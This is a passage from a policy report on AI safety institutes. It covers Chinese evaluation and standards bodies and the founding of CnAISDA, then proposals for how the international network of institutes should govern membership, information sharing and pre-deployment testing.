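They recommended the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the industry ministry, as a partner on evaluations. Its testing platform, Fangsheng, includes a safety benchmark of 400,000 questions in Chinese. In the first round in early 2024, CAICT tested eight models on 7,343 questions about subjects such as dangerous chemicals, gender bias and "anti-human tendencies". It gave each model one score for appropriate answers and a separate safety score that also counted refusals, so a model could get a high safety score by refusing many questions.

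CAICT published the scores without naming the models. Experts told Elmgren and Guest that companies took part in CAICT's evaluations largely because a good score helped them sell their products. It was also unclear what some questions measured. For example, one category covered "appeals for rights" by an AI system, which might reflect worries about loss of control or just about misleading users.

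The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institution, had published more clearly comparable research. Its SALAD-Bench test covers help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. However, the laboratory's main purpose is to support China's AI industry and make technical breakthroughs. Elmgren and Guest recommended it for both research and international cooperation. They knew of no international cooperation on safety that it had organised, but based that part of the recommendation on its plans and its senior staff's attendance at international meetings.

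For standards, they chose TC260, a cybersecurity committee within China's national standards body. In September 2024 it published a voluntary framework covering risks ranging from bias to loss of human control. Its earlier guidance on testing generative AI also told companies to consider long-term risks such as deception, but specified no tests for them. The first draft of a more authoritative national standard based on that guidance left out the long-term risks.

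According to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026), TC260's AI safety working group met in May 2026 to discuss 16 proposed national standards, with more than 350 people attending from over 200 organisations.

The other two recommendations were for international cooperation. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance does policy research but no technical work, so it resembles the British and American institutes less closely. It runs an annual international forum, and its staff take part in unofficial talks with foreign experts. Its leaders, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, are well connected to Chinese policymakers.

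The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence develops and tests advanced models, but Elmgren and Guest thought its most important safety work was bringing scientists together. It helped organise dialogues at which Chinese and Western experts warned of catastrophic risks. Its evaluation platform, FlagEval, tests whether models will help with cyberattacks and whether they will slander the Communist Party. It had no tests of whether a model could escape human control.

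Elmgren and Guest did not endorse every kind of cooperation with these organisations. They were also wary of some other candidates, including the Peng Cheng Laboratory, which had close military ties. They considered the Cyberspace Administration of China an undesirable partner because it is the main online censor, but it also reviews generative AI products before companies can offer them to the public. A search for suitable partners could therefore exclude the Chinese body with the most direct power to stop a dangerous model.

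### CnAISDA

China launched its equivalent of an AI safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI Action Summit. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes it as an attempt to gain China "a seat at the table" among the institutes.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes China's institute as a coalition of existing organisations with little capacity of its own. Its members included CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Tsinghua's governance institute co-hosted the launch. The 2024 study had therefore identified most of the important participants before the association existed. Canada, France and India had also spread their institutes' work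 across existing organisations.

CnAISDA mainly represented China in international discussions and advised the government. It did not test models itself, though several members did. Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas they put the UK institute's budget at £50 million a year. The association's website was only in English, and its English name puts "safety" before "development" while its Chinese name puts it after, which suggests that it was designed largely for foreign audiences.

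Fu Ying wrote that CnAISDA had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which part of the state backed it. It fits the first-wave definition poorly because its official status is uncertain and it has no technical staff of its own. It does carry out cooperation, one of the three functions, and its members do much of the research and standards work.

With this arrangement, Beijing did not have to choose a winner among competing organisations, and foreign institutes gained an obvious first contact. Working with individual members can still be difficult. By June 2025 the US had placed the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations named on it. Singapore, however, had worked with the academy on red-teaming.

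CnAISDA's effect on policy within China was harder to see. In December 2024 an industry alliance led by CAICT published safety commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, but that was before the association launched. Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (October 2025) that the association still faced obstacles to turning its ambition into influence.

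CnAISDA was still bringing people together on 18 July 2026, when it organised a private meeting in Shanghai about frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026). The announced themes were evaluation, standards and cooperation, almost exactly the functions Araujo and colleagues had described. However, hosting a discussion about evaluations is a form of cooperation and is very different from running them.

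## How the Network should be organised

When the Network first met in November 2024, it had no formal rules for admitting members or making decisions. Adan and colleagues thought it was more like a gathering of separate bodies than a single organisation. They expected a clearer structure to make members feel more responsible for the Network, and they proposed a fairly modest one.

### Choosing what to work on

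Adan and colleagues suggested three tests for a possible project. The topic should be urgent and important for AI safety. It should suit the institutes, which are more technical than most parts of government. And the institutes should achieve more by working on it together than separately. Of the topics governments listed in Seoul, they thought standards, information sharing and evaluations met these tests particularly well.

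The Network's members could agree on good practice, although the Network itself does not set standards. Adan and colleagues wanted them to start with safety frameworks, in which a company explains what precautions it will take as its models become more capable. A framework might commit a company to protect a model better against theft once the model can help someone make a biological weapon. Several companies had promised in Seoul to publish frameworks by February 2025, but by the time of the paper only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were known to have done so. Institutes could test whether the promised precautions work, which would help governments tell a serious framework from a superficial one.

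They would let others decide how much risk is acceptable, because that depends more on values than on evidence. An institute can estimate how much a model helps an inexperienced hacker, but whether the public should accept that danger in return for the model's benefits is a political choice. But this boundary is hard to keep. Adan and colleagues also hoped that joint work on evaluations would produce shared expectations about "appropriate safety thresholds", and setting any threshold requires a view of how much risk is too much.

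The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted the AI Safety Institutes to work together on difficult problems in evaluation methods and to align their procedures, so that a company could deal more easily with testers in several countries. It made an exception for tests that touch on national security, whose methods might best be shared only with countries that already exchange intelligence and can keep the material secure.

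### What members should tell one another

Some information that helps an institute test a model could also help a rival country or company build a better one. Adan and colleagues gave as examples the model's internal design and the techniques testers use to bring out its abilities. Sharing test results would inform institutes that lack access to the model, but companies might be less willing to allow testing if ten governments would see the results.

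The paper took its examples of low-risk information from *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) by Lara Thurnherr, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. For each kind of information, Thurnherr asked whether it could expose a company's secrets and whether a leak could help someone build or misuse a powerful model.

Thurnherr proposes that institutes share clearly low-risk information with the whole Network by default, including testing software and definitions of an AI incident. Institutes would decide case by case on a "gray area" that includes detailed test methods and the results of tests on released models. They would not give the Network access to unreleased models, though they might still share such sensitive material with a trusted ally. Pre-release test results would stay in the most sensitive category until the company releases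 the model, then move to the gray area.

Araujo and Guest commented on the paper, so its agreement with their own paper is not independent support. Thurnherr expected her sorting to need frequent revision. For example, if the institutes gained more power to demand information, they would have less need to protect their good relations with companies.

Adan and colleagues thought members could share a good deal informally or through bilateral agreements. They also wanted the Network to develop secure channels, like those the Financial Action Task Force helps national financial intelligence units use, and perhaps eventually a central clearing house.

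### Three grades of membership

More members would bring the Network money, staff and legitimacy. But new members might have little expertise or weak cybersecurity, and existing members might not want to work with rivals. Adan and colleagues proposed three grades of membership to manage these problems.

| Grade | Who could join | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute or equivalent body | Vote, lead working groups, use everything shared across the Network | Take part in all activities and help run the Network, for example by hosting meetings |
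| Associate | Countries whose work on AI safety is at an early stage | Join working groups, use selected resources, follow decisions without a vote | Contribute to working groups and share relevant information |
| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies | Join particular groups or projects, use selected resources | Give expert advice and support public engagement |

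The associate grade could include both beginners and countries that do substantial safety work but that core members do not trust, because of political rivalry or weak cybersecurity. Beginners would benefit from as much help as possible, whereas core members would want to limit what a rival learns, so the same set of "selected resources" is unlikely to suit both groups.

The grades would also have been awkward for some founding members. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, reported that neither Kenya nor Australia had said clearly whether it would set up an institute. On a strict reading of the criteria, both might have become non-voting associates in a network they had helped to found. The Network's announcements simply list ten members. The Australian Government acknowledged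 that it was still setting up its institute when it signed an agreement with the UK in 2026.

For the San Francisco meeting, CSIS recommended that members' influence match the money, staff and expertise they contributed, whereas Adan and colleagues would give every core member full voting rights. Under the CSIS proposal, the US would try to lead but would have to earn the position by committing resources, and new members might have to show that they could contribute.

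This arrangement would give governments a reason to invest in their institutes, but it would also give the most influence to the country with the most to protect. CSIS argued openly that the US should lead because the Network's work would mainly affect American companies, and that membership would help the US influence how the EU applied its rules to them. Microsoft, one of those companies, funded the paper. Equal votes among core members would protect smaller countries better but would give governments less reason to spend more than the minimum.

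### Who would run the Network

In 2024 the British and American institutes did most of the organising, with help from other agencies such as the US State Department. Adan and colleagues proposed a small secretariat to take over this work. Countries with the most developed institutes, probably the UK and the US, would have permanent seats, and one to three other core members would serve in rotation. The secretariat would arrange meetings and help circulate information, but would not become a centre of power.

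They also considered placing the secretariat inside a single institute, either the British one because of its resources or the American one because most leading companies are in the US. Other options were housing it in the OECD or the UN, or rotating it fully among members, as in the G7. They thought these options might be worth exploring once the Network was more firmly established.

The Future Society, a policy organisation, compared similar options in *Safer together*. Rotating the host spreads influence, but each new host can change the priorities, and experience disappears with every handover. A permanent host country offers continuity, though other members may suspect it of bias. An international organisation would bring legitimacy and a fairer way of sharing costs, but its procedures could slow the response to new risks and make it harder for companies to provide models.

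The mixed secretariat would reduce the disruption of full rotation. It would do less about bias, since the UK and the US would keep their seats while the other members rotated. It would also rely on both governments staying committed to the Network.

Working groups would do most of the detailed work, each made up of the members with the most to contribute on its topic. Adan and colleagues feared that ten members with different priorities might otherwise settle for the little they could all agree on. Standing groups would handle lasting tasks, such as monitoring AI incidents. Project groups would produce something specific, such as a new safety evaluation, and then close. They could also include a company or a Chinese research institution on a trial basis, since the cooperation would end with the project if it went badly.

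Adan and colleagues wanted joint funding to pay for the secretariat and to help poorer members take part. Contributions could be voluntary at first and might later follow a formula based on factors such as GDP. Companies and foundations could sponsor particular projects, but only under stronger transparency rules.

The money announced in San Francisco came as separate pledges for particular work rather than as a common budget. SIIA, a software industry association, reported that South Korea had pledged $7.2 million over four years for its research on synthetic content, and that the US Agency for International Development had allocated $3.8 million to projects in partner countries. Other contributors included Australia's science agency, two philanthropic organisations and the AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies support.

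### An unreleased model that is good at hacking

Suppose an American company lets the UK institute test an unreleased model, and the institute finds that the model can break into well-defended computer networks. Under the proposals, the institute would tell the company first, and the company could strengthen its safeguards. The US institute would probably learn of the result through its bilateral arrangements, as it did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

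Other core members could use anything shared across the Network, but the UK would not have to share this result. It might warn Canada and Australia, with which it already exchanges intelligence, but tell Kenya nothing. An associate would learn nothing about the model, though it might later receive general advice on testing for hacking ability. Another AI company with observer status might help a working group design such tests without hearing about the result.

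Once the company released the model, the UK could reconsider how much to tell the others. Other countries clearly want such findings. In April 2026 the UK institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

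Adan and colleagues advised against giving the whole Network pre-deployment access for the time being. Shared access would let the other members test the model themselves and save companies from dealing with each institute separately. But technical details could leak through a member with weak security and help someone else reproduce a dangerous ability. Companies might not want to depend on the Network's membership rules, particularly since the EU AI Office can enforce the law against them. The Network also had no leverage over companies, whereas the British and American governments had some because the companies were in their jurisdictions.

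The two governments' unequal influence became clear in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), it wanted to make sure the systems were secure before companies shared them with partners. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the administration reversed its position in October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

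In the example, the UK test might therefore never happen, or happen too late to influence the release. Adan and colleagues had worried about leaks and reluctant companies, but here an allied government interrupted access. Giving the whole Network access would probably have been no safer, because the White House could have made the same request about every foreign institute. *Safer together* had warned that institutes relying on one another for critical safety work would suffer if political tensions ended their cooperation.

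### China and the companies

The case for including China was that it develops some of the most advanced AI, that dangerous systems can cause harm across borders, and that Beijing had shown some willingness to discuss safety. But existing members saw China as a rival, and the US in particular feared that it would misuse AI. Adan and colleagues proposed partial inclusion. China could become an associate and attend only some discussions, much as its officials had joined some meetings at Bletchley. Alternatively, the Network could admit individual scientists or research institutions as observers.

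Partial inclusion is easiest to defend for information that Thurnherr rated low-risk. For example, Chinese and Western testers could agree on what counts as an AI incident without revealing how to make a model better at hacking. But even limited participation faced strong political opposition in the US. TIME reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said in a recorded speech to the San Francisco meeting that the Chinese Communist Party must not "write the rules of the road".

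China was still not a member in July 2026, even though it now had CnAISDA to represent it. The political difficulty remained. A US government statement, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), lists countering "authoritarian influence" among the aims of US participation. IAPS's 2026 proposals for a US-China channel on AI incidents are bilateral, so the two countries could adopt them without settling whether China should join the Network.

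AI companies have expertise that the institutes need, but close ties could lead to regulatory capture, or at least the appearance of it. Adan and colleagues would admit companies only as observers, and only to groups where their knowledge is especially useful. A company might help standardise test methods but should not necessarily have a say in the Network's priorities. The Network could also limit companies to certain meetings or formal consultations, and admit only those that have kept their voluntary safety commitments.

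Companies have since attended the Network's meetings in San Francisco, San Diego and Seoul, which has given them much of the contact that the paper recommended. The official accounts do not mention the safeguards that were supposed to come with it, such as observer status or conditions for taking part.

### The Network after San Francisco

In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), the founding members agreed to prioritise research, testing, guidance and inclusion. Their plans for common testing practices and joint exercises were close to what Adan and colleagues wanted. But they promised to share research and test results only "as appropriate", which left each institute free to decide what to share. The statement mentions neither companies' safety frameworks nor grades of membership.

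The paper and the mission statement both built on what governments had agreed in Seoul, so the overlap between them is not evidence that IAPS influenced the members. The joint Llama exercise resembled one of the proposed project groups, but the institutes had finished it before the meeting.

The Network took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to new priorities and the need for the science of testing to keep up with the technology. It does not explain why "safety" was dropped, but the British and American institutes had both removed the word from their own names earlier that year.

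The UK also became Network Coordinator, a year after the US served as the first chair. Having a single country lead the work is closer to rotating leadership than to the IAPS proposal, which would give the UK and the US permanent seats.

It is less clear how far the US still takes part. Rost (2026) wrote in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the US had withdrawn from joint testing and that the Network's coordinating role was "increasingly nominal", but mentioned this only in passing and did not specify which exercises the US had left. NIST reported in February 2026 that CAISI had hosted the San Diego meeting and would continue to promote American interests in the Network. The UK institute still listed the US as a member in July.

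The US has therefore not left the Network, and it helps shape the guidance. But it may have stopped taking part in the joint tests, since neither the American nor the British account mentions a recent one.

The principles that the members agreed on in San Diego cover matters such as repeatable methods and a model's performance in different languages. But according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members had not settled what information evaluators should share and what they should withhold. This was one of the three priorities in the IAPS paper, published more than a year earlier.

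The Network completed its first best-practice document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's abilities and keeping records of a test. It builds on existing guidance, especially a NIST publication. The document is the clearest match with what Adan and colleagues proposed, though it covers how to test a model but not what a company should do after a worrying result.

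Individual members also took on some of the open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing complete AI systems rather than models alone, and France's about what to test when money and time are short. On information sharing, Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible about the purpose and methods of an evaluation, but would withhold sensitive material such as the data used in weapons and hacking tests. This is close to Thurnherr's position. Together, these contributions suggest that the members can divide up work without formal working groups.

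More sensitive exchanges have continued outside the Network. In October 2026 the UK and Canada renewed a partnership that dates from May 2024. According to the UK government's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they agreed to share information better, using the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for sensitive reports where appropriate, and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. In the hacking example, Canada could now learn of the British result through an intelligence channel, while Japan or Kenya would need a separate arrangement. Adan and colleagues had expected governments to prefer bilateral sharing for such material, but the UK-Canada partnership already existed when they wrote.
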